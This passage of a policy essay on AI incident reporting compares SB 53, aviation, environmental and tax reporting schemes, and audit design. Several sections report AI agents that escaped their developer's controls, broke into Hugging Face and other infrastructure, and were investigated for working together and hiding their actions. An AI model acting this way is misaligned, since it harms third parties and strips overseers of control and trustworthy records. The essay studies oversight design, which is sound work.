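SB 53's protections might not settle this dispute even if a court accepted all of the researchers' account. The statute protects disclosures to government authorities and to certain people inside the company, and METR is a private organisation. An employee who accurately describes a danger to an outside evaluator may therefore have less protection than one who tells a manager the same thing. If the three researchers had made a protected disclosure, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have fired them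 for the policy violations alone.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco for losing control of AI agents, including in July, when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company tested models it knew to be dangerous without adequate safeguards and misled the public about how closely it supervised them. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

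The complaint's caption cites the Unfair Competition Law, a general ban on unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and the civil code on public nuisance, which covers harms to a whole community. It does not cite SB 53. Vinyas (2026), in *Vinyas's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, breaks the unfair competition claim into creating a nuisance, deceiving the public, and developing powerful models without matching safeguards. None of these depends on a missing or false incident report. The state therefore appears not to be seeking an SB 53 fine, and the case is unlikely to test whether such fines make reports truthful.

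The allegations also concern reporting. California Attorney General Bonta served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The complaint accuses the company of answering the state's subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages, and of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, describes this as a charge of obstructing the investigation. These are one side's allegations, and OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

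The older Unfair Competition Law has advantages for the state. Its penalties are only $2,500 per violation, but courts have often counted one violation for each person misled. If a company misled 10,000 customers, the maximum would be $25 million, more than the $20 million contract. The state also does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. Private groups can use the law too. Four of them filed Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX, seeking court orders over similar incidents.

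Such lawsuits could encourage or discourage disclosure. They make concealment more expensive, since a firm that hides an incident may later face far more than SB 53's $1 million. But according to the complaint, OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and the state then used that number as evidence against it. Other developers' lawyers will have noticed, and if a candid answer can become evidence in a much larger case, such lawsuits raise *C*, the cost of reporting, as well as the cost of getting caught.

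### Firms that would rather not know

Critics of heavy penalties argue that they discourage firms from looking for problems, and a firm can report only what it has found. Jennifer Arlen, a legal scholar, made this argument about corporate crime in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994). A company that monitors its staff deters some crimes but also uncovers others, for which it must then pay. If the fines are large enough, monitoring less may be cheaper.

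The earlier example shows how this could happen with AI incidents. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance this quarter of an incident that the developer will notice only if it runs extra monitoring. Suppose also, as before, that a report would cost $20 million and that outsiders uncover one hidden incident in five. With a fine of $1 million, a developer that found the incident would hide it, at an expected cost of $200,000. Since the chance of an incident is 10 percent, the expected cost of looking is just $20,000. With a fine of $300 million, the developer would report the incident and lose $20 million, so the expected cost of looking rises to $2 million. The higher fine makes the developer more honest about the incidents it finds, but also gives it more reason to skip the extra monitoring.

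California's deadline starts when a developer discovers an incident, so a developer that never discovers one can't miss the deadline. New York's reasonable-belief test makes it harder to ignore evidence that staff already have, but it doesn't cover evidence that nobody collected. Monitoring also lets a firm fix faults early, before they do more damage. In this example, that benefit would have to be worth more than $2 million a quarter, plus the price of the monitoring, to make monitoring worthwhile for the firm.

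Defenders of penalties reply that the law can require firms to monitor for incidents. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework that includes how it identifies critical safety incidents. A developer that switches off the monitoring it promised breaks the law even if no incident occurs. That violation is also easier to prove than a hidden incident, because an inspector can compare the promise with the monitoring records without knowing what the monitoring would have caught.

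The reply is sound in principle, but SB 53 implements it weakly. Each developer writes its own framework, so it can promise only "appropriate monitoring", which leaves little to enforce. The fines for breaking that promise and for concealing an incident are each at most $1 million. With the concealment fine at that level, not looking saves the developer in the example only $20,000 a quarter plus the price of the monitoring, so the penalty for not monitoring could be enough if the state checked often. If the fine for concealment were $300 million, not looking would save more than $2 million a quarter, and a $1 million penalty would no longer outweigh that. A legislature that raised the fine for concealment would therefore also need to raise the fine for failing to monitor, and to specify some minimum monitoring itself. Smaller frontier developers need no framework, so SB 53 requires them to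 report incidents but not to look for them.

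## The view that protected reporters tell more

A large fine can discourage a firm from looking for incidents. Aviation regulators had a similar problem with individuals, because a pilot who expects punishment for a mistake will probably not report it. The regulators therefore promised, within limits, not to punish mistakes that people report.

Supporters of this approach value a report mainly for what others can learn from it. *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007) traces the first American reporting system to December 1974, when a TWA airliner hit high ground on its approach to Washington and 92 people died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly crashed on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots but nobody outside the airline.

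Near misses like United's are far more common than disasters. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite a hospital study in which 82 percent of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1 percent did major harm. Often only the people involved know about a near miss, so an authority depends on their willingness to report it. GAIN Working Group E, a group of aviation safety specialists, recommends a "just culture", in which staff can safely admit errors but know they will still be punished for recklessness or sabotage.

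### How NASA keeps names from the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses American pilots and can suspend them, started a voluntary reporting programme in April 1975. Within months it had NASA, which has no power over pilots, collect the reports instead. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the rules of NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS).

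Suppose a pilot mishears an instruction and descends 1,000 feet too low, but nobody is hurt. She describes the mistake on a NASA form, which has a separate strip for her name and contact details. NASA staff first check whether the report concerns a crime or an accident. If it did, they would send it, with her name, to the FAA and either the Justice Department or the accident investigators.

Her report concerns neither, so an analyst may use the strip to contact her with questions. NASA then stamps the strip with the date and returns it to her without keeping a copy. Staff delete everything that could identify the people in the report and, according to NASA (2021), the companies as well. The FAA has promised not to ask for the original report, and its regulations forbid it to use ASRS reports to punish anyone.

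If the FAA spots the descent on radar, it can still open a case against the pilot, because it did not learn of the mistake from her report. She then produces her stamped strip. The FAA may find that she broke the rules, but it will not fine or suspend her if the mistake was inadvertent, she reported it within 10 days of when she knew or should have known of it, and she had no other violation in the previous five years. The event must also not have involved a crime, an accident or evidence of incompetence.

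The ASRS identification strip is useful to a pilot only because the FAA might catch her by other means. ASRS therefore depends on ordinary enforcement as well as trust, much as Kaplow and Shavell's reduced penalties for self-reporting do.

Wei and Heim describe ASRS as the gold standard of voluntary reporting, with more than two million reports since 1975. The FAA says NASA has never breached the system's confidentiality. But *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up?* (Toffel and Short, 2007) points out that as late as 2004 neither agency had a formal national programme to measure how well the system worked. Its reputation rests largely on the number of reports and the hazards analysts have found in them.

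### A duty to report, joined to protection

Denmark made reporting compulsory as well as protected. In 1997 the freedom of information law required its aviation authority to release the contents of pilots' reports. Airlines objected, and according to Christensen, the authority received half as many reports in 1998 as in 1996. Air traffic controllers also kept quiet about their mistakes for fear of punishment.

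Denmark's parliament unanimously changed the law in 2001. According to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024), pilots, controllers, mechanics and airports must now report certain events or face a fine. Those who report within 72 hours are immune from prosecution and discipline, unless the event involved an accident, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. Breaking the confidentiality of a report is an offence. If a pilot reports a controller's mistake, the controller keeps immunity only by reporting it too, so each has a reason to report in case the other does.

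In the first year Danish controllers filed 980 reports, compared with 15 the year before, according to GAIN Working Group E. That comparison overstates the increase for any one kind of event. Reports of losses of separation, in which two aircraft come closer than the rules allow, roughly tripled, from 15 to between 40 and 50. Most of the other reports concerned events that controllers had not previously reported at all. Reports from pilots, who already had a reporting system, rose by more than 75 percent, according to *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (ICAO, 2003), which Denmark presented to an international conference.

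Even these smaller increases don't isolate the effect of protection, because the duty to report began at the same time. The fall after 1997 is better evidence that confidentiality matters, because it followed a loss of confidentiality, with no change in the duty to report. But this evidence comes from comparing only two years, and the accident investigators also stopped passing supplementary information to the authority.

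The European Union adopted a similar combination in a 2003 directive and later in Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015. Aviation staff must report listed occurrences within 72 hours, and their employer then has 72 hours to notify the national authority. National authorities may not start proceedings over inadvertent breaches that they know about only from these reports. Employers may not penalise staff for what a report contains, whether they filed it or are mentioned in it. These protections do not cover wilful misconduct or serious disregard of an obvious risk, and national criminal law still applies.

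### Firms that reported their own breaches

Aviation schemes mostly protect individuals, but the Audit Policy of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), launched in 1995, protects companies. A firm that finds a breach through its own audits, discloses it within 21 days and corrects it, usually within 60 days, can have its penalty reduced or waived. The EPA also gives a loose assurance that it will not refer the case for criminal prosecution. Breaches that caused serious harm and repeats of recent breaches do not qualify. Nearly 3,500 facilities disclosed breaches between 1997 and 2003, ranging from missing paperwork to missing pollution controls.

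*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that firms that disclosed breaches and committed to policing themselves went on to comply better and pollute less. Regulators also moved their enforcement effort away from these firms. An earlier version (2008) measured abnormal releases of toxic chemicals, such as those from ruptured tanks. Releases fell at facilities that already had clean records, but there was no evidence of a fall at facilities with poor records.

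The research gives only limited support to the view that protected firms tell more. It tested whether disclosure was a sign of good behaviour, not whether leniency made firms' disclosures more complete. The data on toxic releases came from an inventory that facilities fill in themselves, so part of the fall could reflect weaker reporting. Fear also seems to have influenced who came forward. Toffel and Short conclude in a 2007 review that firms are most likely to report themselves when they expect to get caught, for example after a recent inspection or prosecution, although not every study has found this.

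### What AI developers get for reporting

Wei and Heim examined incident reporting in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They found that few systems try both to learn from incidents and to hold someone accountable for them, because the two purposes usually require opposite designs.

| Design choice | To learn from incidents | To hold someone accountable |
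|---|---|---|
| Who receives reports | Often an agency that cannot punish, such as NASA | A regulator |
| Which events | Near misses and hazards as well as harm | Mostly deaths, serious injuries and other severe harm |
| Duty to report | Usually voluntary, with some protection from liability | Usually compulsory, with penalties for silence |
| Identity | Removed, or kept confidential | The authority knows which company reported |
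| What follows | Shared findings and warnings | Investigation and enforcement |

Denmark's system is unusual because it makes reporting compulsory and also protects reporters. Wei and Heim suggest that governments with both aims may need separate systems.

California's SB 53 mostly follows the accountability model, since it has compulsory reports and fines. The Office of Emergency Services cannot sue a developer, but the Attorney General can, and is among the officials who may hold the reports and pass them on. New York's DIGIT is part of a regulator. Neither office is as separate from enforcement as NASA is from the FAA.

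SB 53's exemption from the public records law supports learning, but it gives developers no immunity from the state and doesn't by itself stop a court from ordering a developer to hand over its own copy. Fear of litigation is a common reason for not reporting. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72 percent of physicians said they would be more likely to file incident reports if the reports were safe from legal discovery, although people don't always do what they say they will.

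Under the European Code of Practice, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. A report therefore doesn't establish liability, but the AI Office can still act on the facts in it. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* proposes going further, partly because OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face break-in but not about an earlier incident. It suggests a safe harbour like the one in aviation, which would protect firms from some penalties because they reported. Under a softer version, the Office would presume that providers that report all their incidents are acting in good faith, and would monitor them instead of sanctioning them.

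The softer version has a practical weakness, because the Office cannot tell whether a provider has reported everything. Under the Danish rule, officials do not need to know this, because immunity covers only the reported event and a person who conceals another event can still be punished for it.

### Pilots and frontier developers

A pilot who reports a mistake risks a fine or a suspended licence, and the FAA can remove both risks. But no safety regulator can remove the commercial and legal costs a frontier developer faces. In the earlier example, a Californian safe harbour would spare the developer the fine but not the loss of its contract. A European safe harbour would be worth much more, because European fines are far larger.

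Removing names also works less well when few firms are reporting. Denmark had more than 6,000 licence holders in 2003, so a report of a wrong turn on a taxiway could have come from many of them. There are only a few frontier developers, so rivals could often guess which one had an unusual incident.

Companies can be hard to recruit to such schemes. When the Federal Railroad Administration copied ASRS, with NASA again collecting the reports, only 23 of about 800 American railway companies took part, and some later left because they thought the scheme ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would join more readily, because they compete fiercely and currently share little.

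Defenders of protection can point to the EPA's policy, which drew thousands of disclosures from companies. Rewards other than leniency are also possible. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) propose that only developers that contribute safety information should receive it from the others. A developer would then gain from reporting even when it had no fine to avoid.

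Governments could also protect employees. Unlike SB 53's whistleblowers, an engineer who accidentally gave a model internet access during a test would be reporting her own mistake. A channel like ASRS would let her describe it to an agency that could not punish her and would not name her employer. She would also need protection from dismissal and from any confidentiality agreement she had signed. Aviation has at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for staff, but the FAA runs some of them with trade unions, which barely exist in the AI industry.

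All of these schemes leave out the events that do the most harm. ASRS and the Danish law exclude accidents, and the EPA excludes breaches that caused serious harm. State AI laws mostly cover such events. If California copied aviation's limits, most of the incidents that developers must report would get no protection, and the protected events would mostly be ones that nobody has to report.

The aviation model therefore suits the control near misses that federal agencies have invited developers to report voluntarily. Wei and Heim find general agreement that people should not be punished for reporting their own near misses, since these harm no one. Granting a company immunity for deaths because it reported them would go well beyond what aviation allows.

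### What a count of reports can show

The number of voluntary reports is a poor guide to how often something happens. Danish air traffic control reports rose 65-fold in a year without a matching rise in danger. Similarly, a change in legal protection could raise or lower California's annual incident totals even if the models behaved as before.

Reports of runway incursions by Danish private pilots, in which an aircraft enters a runway when it should not, show how hard it is to tell a change in reporting from a change in the number of incursions. Reports rose from 23 in 2002 to 52 in 2003, following a safety campaign, and then fell to 9 by 2006. The campaign probably made pilots more likely to report, so incursions may not have become more common. The later fall looks more like a real improvement, because the total number of reports to the authority held steady, averaging about 3,700 a year,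 but private pilots might have tired of reporting.

People who run these systems reply that they read reports to find causes, not to calculate rates. Most of the Danish incursions involved leisure flying at a single airport with a complicated layout and many training flights. Officials could learn that from a few dozen reports without knowing how many incursions had gone unreported.

When an authority needs to know how often incidents occur, it can compare several sources. Wei and Heim cite a study estimating that 91 percent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reached the FAA's systems. At least ten other sources supplemented the main one. Customers, cloud providers and outside evaluators might similarly report AI incidents, though each would see only some of them.

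### What secrecy costs

If a model repeatedly evades its developer's controls, people outside the company have an interest in knowing, even before anyone is hurt. Manufacturers of other products have used confidential court settlements to keep defects from the public, and a confidential reporting system could let an AI developer do the same. Confidentiality would also deprive researchers of evidence they need to challenge the official account.

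Danish officials would answer that a right to read reports does the public little good if nobody files them. In exchange for keeping the reports secret, parliament required the authority to publish statistics from them twice a year. The authority's annual reports were mainly figures until 2003, when it added analysis and an account of how it had responded. A regulator publishing similar reports on AI would have to choose between useful detail and real anonymity more often than the Danish authority does, because there are so few frontier developers.

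Openness can also create risks. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) asked 23 experts what a report on a compromised AI agent should contain. Their list includes the agent's memory, tools and degree of autonomy. The experts also warned that reports could leak sensitive data and that attackers might target the reporting system. NASA's practice of returning the strip bearing the reporter's name partly addresses these risks, because nobody can steal a name from the agency once it no longer holds it, but technical details would still need protection.

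SB 53 gives the state no authority to share incident reports with other developers exposed to the same failure, which is hard to justify on these grounds. A second company could repeat a mistake that California already knew about, much as TWA's crew repeated United's. LawAI recommends letting the state send those developers confidential alerts and publish urgent anonymised findings before the annual report.

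## The view that only checked answers count

A pilot with full legal protection can still leave the worst detail out of her report, and a firm facing a large fine can gamble that nobody will find out. Supporters of verification therefore want governments to ask mainly for facts that someone else also knows. A developer has little reason to deny that its model injured a customer if the customer's hospital has already reported the injury to the state. On the strictest version of this view, a regulator should ask only questions whose answers it can check.

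### Danish tax returns

Danish employers report their staff's wages to the tax agency, and banks report the interest they pay. The agency therefore knows much of a person's income before it sees the tax return. For other income, such as a plumber's earnings from private customers, it usually relies on what the taxpayer reports.

Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, measured how much this matters using a representative sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers. The tax agency thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half and did not audit the other half. The next year it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both halves.

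The auditors found that taxpayers had left out about 0.3 percent of the income that third parties also reported, and roughly 40 percent of the income that no one else reported. Third parties report nearly all Danish income, so overall evasion was only about 2 percent. The letters and the earlier audits led people to declare more of the income that no one else reported, but had no effect on the rest.

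In Becker's terms, the chance of getting caught is close to 1 for a salary, because the agency only has to compare two numbers. Kleven and colleagues found that whether people had self-reported income predicted evasion much better than personal characteristics such as sex or marital status. Most Danes who paid full tax on their wages were apparently unable to cheat, whether or not they were willing to.

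The agency chose whom to audit at random, but people's types of income were not randomly assigned, and plumbers may differ from office workers in other ways. The 40 percent is also probably too low, since inspectors can miss cash that left no trace. Applying the result to AI is a bigger difficulty, because a Danish employer gains little by helping an employee hide a salary, while a company that holds facts about an AI developer may depend on the developer's business.

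### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Auditors in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, depended on their clients in this way. Since 1996 the state's most polluting plants have had to submit yearly audits to its Pollution Control Board. Each plant in the study chose and paid a private audit firm, which measured its emissions in three seasons of the year. No audit team could take on more than 15 plants a year, and the Board could withdraw the licence of a firm that filed false reports. But plants paid only about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, when a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were presumably inventing their readings.

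In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues randomly chose about half of 473 plants and worked with the Board to change these arrangements there for two years.

| | Usual system | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, about 24,000 rupees on average | A central fund, 45,000 rupees |
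| Who re-checked the readings | Almost nobody | Engineering colleges, for a random 20 percent |
| Reward for accuracy | None | From the second year, a fee of 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

The colleges came unannounced, typically ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants in the same places. Near the end of the experiment they also visited plants that had kept the usual system, so the researchers could compare the auditors' figures with independent ones in both groups.

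Under the usual system, auditors reported that 93 percent of plants met the limit for suspended particles in boiler smoke, but the colleges found that 59 percent exceeded it. Auditors reported readings between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself for 73 percent of plants, while the colleges found readings in that range at only 19 percent. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

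The new system cut these false readings by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution at the plants where the researchers had assigned and paid them, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors. But auditors under the new system still put 39 percent of particle readings just below the limit, compared with 14 percent for the colleges.

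The plants responded by reducing their average emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, or by 0.11 to 0.14 if a few extreme readings are capped. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, for which the Board reserved its harshest penalties. In the year before the experiment, the Board had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants. The threat of penalties gave plants a reason to care whether an audit was accurate.

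Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package and cannot say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy payments began, which suggests that the payments themselves had an effect. The researchers also argue that the changes depend on one another. A plant could bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody re-checked the readings, and an auditor who hopes a plant will hire him again has a reason to be lenient. A legislature that copied only one of the changes could not count on the same result.

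The reform did nothing about plants that filed no audit. About 30 percent of plants didn't file in a typical year under either system, usually on the grounds that the rule did not apply to them. A developer that quietly decides it is below the computing threshold would likewise escape checks on filed reports.

### Reading a sample of the log

The Gujarat colleges re-checked only a fifth of the readings. An auditor of AI incident reports could likewise read a random sample of the events in a developer's log and look for any that the firm should have reported. If the log holds *N* events, of which the firm wrongly left *k* unreported, and the auditor reads *n*, the chance of finding at least one is

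1 − C(*N* − *k*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*.

Suppose a log has 200 events and the firm wrongly left 5 of them unreported. An auditor reads 40 entries at random. The chance that the first is harmless is 195/200. If it is, the chance that the second is also harmless is 194/199, and so on. Multiplying the 40 fractions gives a 0.32 chance that she misses all five, so she has a 0.68 chance of finding at least one.

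| Entries read, out of 200 | Chance of finding at least one of 5 hidden events | Chance of finding a single hidden event |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| 40 | 0.68 | 0.20 |
| 80 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.50 |

The first few dozen entries are the most useful. Reading 80 instead of 40 raises the chance of catching a firm with five hidden events by 24 points, while reading another 20 adds only 5. A larger firm also doesn't necessarily require reading more entries. If a log has 2,000 events and the firm hid 50, reading 40 entries still gives a 0.64 chance of catching it.

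Random sampling detects repeated practices well but often misses single events. In the earlier example, a Californian developer that would lose its $20 million contract if caught hides an incident unless the chance of discovery reaches 95 percent. To have that chance of finding one hidden incident in a log of 200 entries, an auditor sampling at random would have to read 190. The auditor would do better to read every entry that the firm's engineers marked as serious and sample the rest.

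The formula also holds only if she recognises every reportable event she reads about. If she recognises only seven in ten, her chance of catching the firm with five hidden events falls from 0.68 to about 0.53. Vague legal definitions make events harder to recognise, so they weaken audits as well as reports.

Sampling fails if the firm can alter the log unnoticed. If staff delete the five entries before the auditor arrives, she will find nothing even if she reads all 195 harmless ones that remain. The colleges in Gujarat avoided this problem by measuring the smoke and waste water themselves. An AI incident is usually over before an auditor arrives, so she needs a record that the firm can't secretly change. If the software numbers each entry, a deletion leaves a gap. If an outside body receives a copy every day, she can compare the two versions. Neither method helps with an event that staff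 never logged.

### Facts that only the developer knows

Some of firms' answers about AI can already be checked against a second source. A cloud provider's bills can help check a declaration of training compute, and hospital records can help check reports of injuries. Website owners and researchers can also find traces of AI agents online. In a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, US Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote that researchers had found nearly 20,000 messages on an abandoned German website from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's.

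An agent that breaks out of a test but gets no further than the company's own network may leave no outside record. A regulator that asked only what it could check would have to stop asking about such events, and would lose the kind of near-miss reports that aviation authorities find useful. The Danish experiment does not justify limiting questions in this way, because taxpayers still declared around 60 percent of the income that nobody else reported. Officials can learn something from an unchecked answer, but they should be wary of relying on it to clear a company or publish an incident rate.

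### What California verifies

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) brought the phrase "trust but verify" into Californian AI policy. Governor Gavin Newsom requested the report in September 2024, the month he vetoed an earlier AI safety bill, SB 1047. Bommasani and colleagues recommended that developers publish information about their systems and that others independently verify their safety claims. They also proposed legal protection for outside evaluators, because a developer might otherwise stop them from testing its models.

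SB 53 follows this approach, according to Singer, Ziosi and colleagues. The state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while government bodies verify what the companies claim. Singer and colleagues admit that California still has to strengthen its capacity to evaluate and assess.

So far SB 53 relies much more on trust than on verification. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reported that SB 1047 would have required annual outside audits of leading companies, but SB 53 doesn't. LawAI points out that SB 53 doesn't let the Office of Emergency Services demand a technical investigation or even a follow-up report. The internal-use summary only has to cover the assessments a developer chooses to make, so a firm can limit what the state learns by assessing its risks less thoroughly. At a hearing in August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who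 chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

### The terms of the OpenAI inquiry

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI let outsiders investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices in July and August. OpenAI had planned one two-day visit but invited them back twice when they raised questions and pointed out gaps in the data. It eventually gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning.

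OpenAI chose the period under review, 26 June to 13 July. Nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later, which probably explains why Blumenthal complained that the investigators had received only a week's data. Mission Local reported that OpenAI had noticed irregular activity as early as May. The inquiry did not cover earlier incidents during training, or the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

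The investigators had to answer seven questions about the agents, such as whether the agents had worked together and tried to conceal what they did. The inquiry did not cover OpenAI's own investigation or its plans to fix the problem, so it could not establish when the company first knew that something was wrong. State reporting deadlines depend on that date. A statutory auditor would have to examine the period before the incident and the company's internal messages as well as the agents' transcripts.

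METR had to take OpenAI's word on some points. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted and that no critical steps had occurred between 26 June and 6 July. METR saw no sign of redaction, but an investigator can seldom prove that the records a company provides are complete.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published account, except the general terms of the inquiry. It allowed at most thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR reported that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions.

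METR took no fee, but it used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models, which did much of the reading. It also acknowledged that its work depends on good relations with AI companies. The investigators worried that a harsh account might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in, and they wrote that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions. METR stands by its findings. An auditor in Gujarat had a similar reason to be lenient, because a dissatisfied plant could hire someone else the next year.

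METR has since said that, for a thorough investigation, investigators should be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR also has some evidence that deeper access leads to firmer conclusions. In its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), METR says the access it had in an earlier review let it put a limit on the risk without the caveats that its previous projects had needed.

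### Powers to compel answers

Companies can refuse voluntary requests, including those from members of Congress. Casar, a US representative, asked OpenAI for its logs of the July incidents. The company replied on 31 August without them and referred him to a conference presentation, a blog post and the METR inquiry. Blumenthal then asked whether OpenAI had refused the investigators any information and why it had limited the period. He used the episode to argue for his Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require independent audits.

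LawAI wants California's Office of Emergency Services to be able to compel records and testimony, order a developer to investigate particular questions, and examine the systems involved, with help from outside experts. The Office could publish its findings. Developers would have to keep evidence of an incident for five years, which would make it harder for a firm to lose its logs before anyone could sample them. LawAI also proposes requiring developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, because otherwise a firm could avoid all these powers by not looking for incidents.

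The Attorney General can already issue subpoenas, as he did to OpenAI, but a subpoena leaves the company to search its own files. The power to have state experts examine the company's systems directly would be more useful.

The SAFE AI Act would go further, with resident government evaluators like the inspectors the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at American nuclear plants. A resident evaluator sees events as they happen, and firms would find it harder to prepare for one. Gujarat's auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could turn on its filters for the day.

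Resident evaluators might grow too close to the developer's staff. Duflo and colleagues cite psychologists who argue that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. The Gujarat experiment is some evidence against this, since the same audit firms became more truthful when the researchers changed who chose and paid them. But those auditors visited for about a day each season, and someone who spends years in a developer's office might be harder to keep independent. That would be a reason to rotate evaluators and have a second team repeat some of their work.

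### Cost, secrecy and a shortage of auditors

The cost objection is fairly weak for the largest firms. The credits METR used were worth less than 0.1 percent of a year's revenue for a company just above California's $500 million threshold. Gujarat paid about $900 per audit, nearly twice the usual price, plus the cost of the re-checks. The burden would be heavier for smaller frontier developers, but a regulator could reduce it by auditing a random selection of them each year, provided none knew in advance whether it would be chosen.

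Trade secrets raise a harder problem, because the records that would settle a question often reveal how a company trains its models. In the METR inquiry, investigators read material on OpenAI's premises that they could not publish, which suggests a partial solution. A law could let auditors see everything and give the regulator a full account, while the public gets a version redacted by the regulator rather than the company. Companies would still have some reason to worry about leaks, because each additional person with access is another target for thieves.

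Auditor independence is now an urgent question because the White House has given developers until 31 December to hire external auditors. If developers choose and pay the auditors themselves, the arrangement will resemble the one that produced false readings in Gujarat. Developers could instead pay into a common fund, and a regulator could appoint the auditors and pay them from it, with another team re-checking a fifth of their work.

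Gujarat could assign auditors at random because it had 42 audit firms in the first year. Far fewer organisations can investigate a frontier model, and experts move between them and the developers. Among the people who wrote or advised on the Carnegie study of SB 53, one has since joined Anthropic, another OpenAI and a third California's Office of Emergency Services. Even with random assignment, an auditor might hope to work for the developer later. A regulator could bar auditors from taking such jobs for a few years, but that would make them harder to recruit.

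## Are false reports mistakes or deliberate?

A state should spend its money on a better form if developers mostly misread questions, and on auditors if they mostly hide information. Officials can seldom tell a developer's motive from one wrong answer, but mistakes and deliberate misreporting tend to leave different patterns across many answers.

### Patterns that separate the two

Suppose a form requires developers to state how many hours an AI agent ran outside its test environment, and officials investigate any run of 12 hours or more. Staff who misread a log will sometimes report too many hours and sometimes too few, but staff who want to avoid an investigation will report too few, often just under 12, much as auditors in Gujarat reported most of their readings as just below the legal limit. If an honest error is equally likely to help or hurt a firm, the chance that five such errors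 all help the firms that made them is 1 in 32.

Clearer instructions should reduce honest mistakes, while checking reports should reduce deliberate misreporting, which should be greatest where nobody checks, as with the Danish income that no third party reported.

The 1 in 32 figure assumes that firms err independently, but one badly placed definition can make every firm err in the same direction, as it did in the 2002 freight survey. Missing reports are even harder to interpret, because forgetting an incident and hiding one both lower the count. To tell them apart, officials would have to find out which incidents are missing.

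### Firms that did not know the rules

The EPA's Toxics Release Inventory requires American factories to report how much of each listed chemical they release. *Noncompliance in Environmental Reporting* (Brehm and Hamilton, 1996) examines which Minnesota facilities broke this rule in 1991. Because officials detect only some violators, its model jointly estimates whether the law covered a facility, whether the facility complied, and whether officials would have detected a violation. Characteristics that suggest ignorance of the rule explained violations better than those that suggest evasion. Violators tended to be small facilities that released or transferred small amounts.

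That is good evidence that many small firms didn't know their duties, but the model uses the type of facility as a sign of ignorance and includes no one's account of what happened. A small factory may also choose not to report because it thinks nobody will check.

Wuellner and Bonauto (2014), in *Exploring the Relationship Between Employer Recordkeeping and Underreporting in the BLS Survey*, compared the injuries that Washington State employers had reported to a 2008 federal survey with workers' compensation claims, which injured workers file themselves. They then interviewed record-keepers at 110 of the workplaces, 42 of which had left out at least one claim they should have reported.

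The employers' errors look like honest mistakes. Ninety percent of the 110 employers broke at least one of four record-keeping rules. Only half of those that kept the official injury log used the official definition of a recordable injury. Of 53 employers that supervised temporary workers, 19 knew that they had to log those workers' injuries. Some employers logged more injuries than the rules require, because they included every injury that led to a medical visit.

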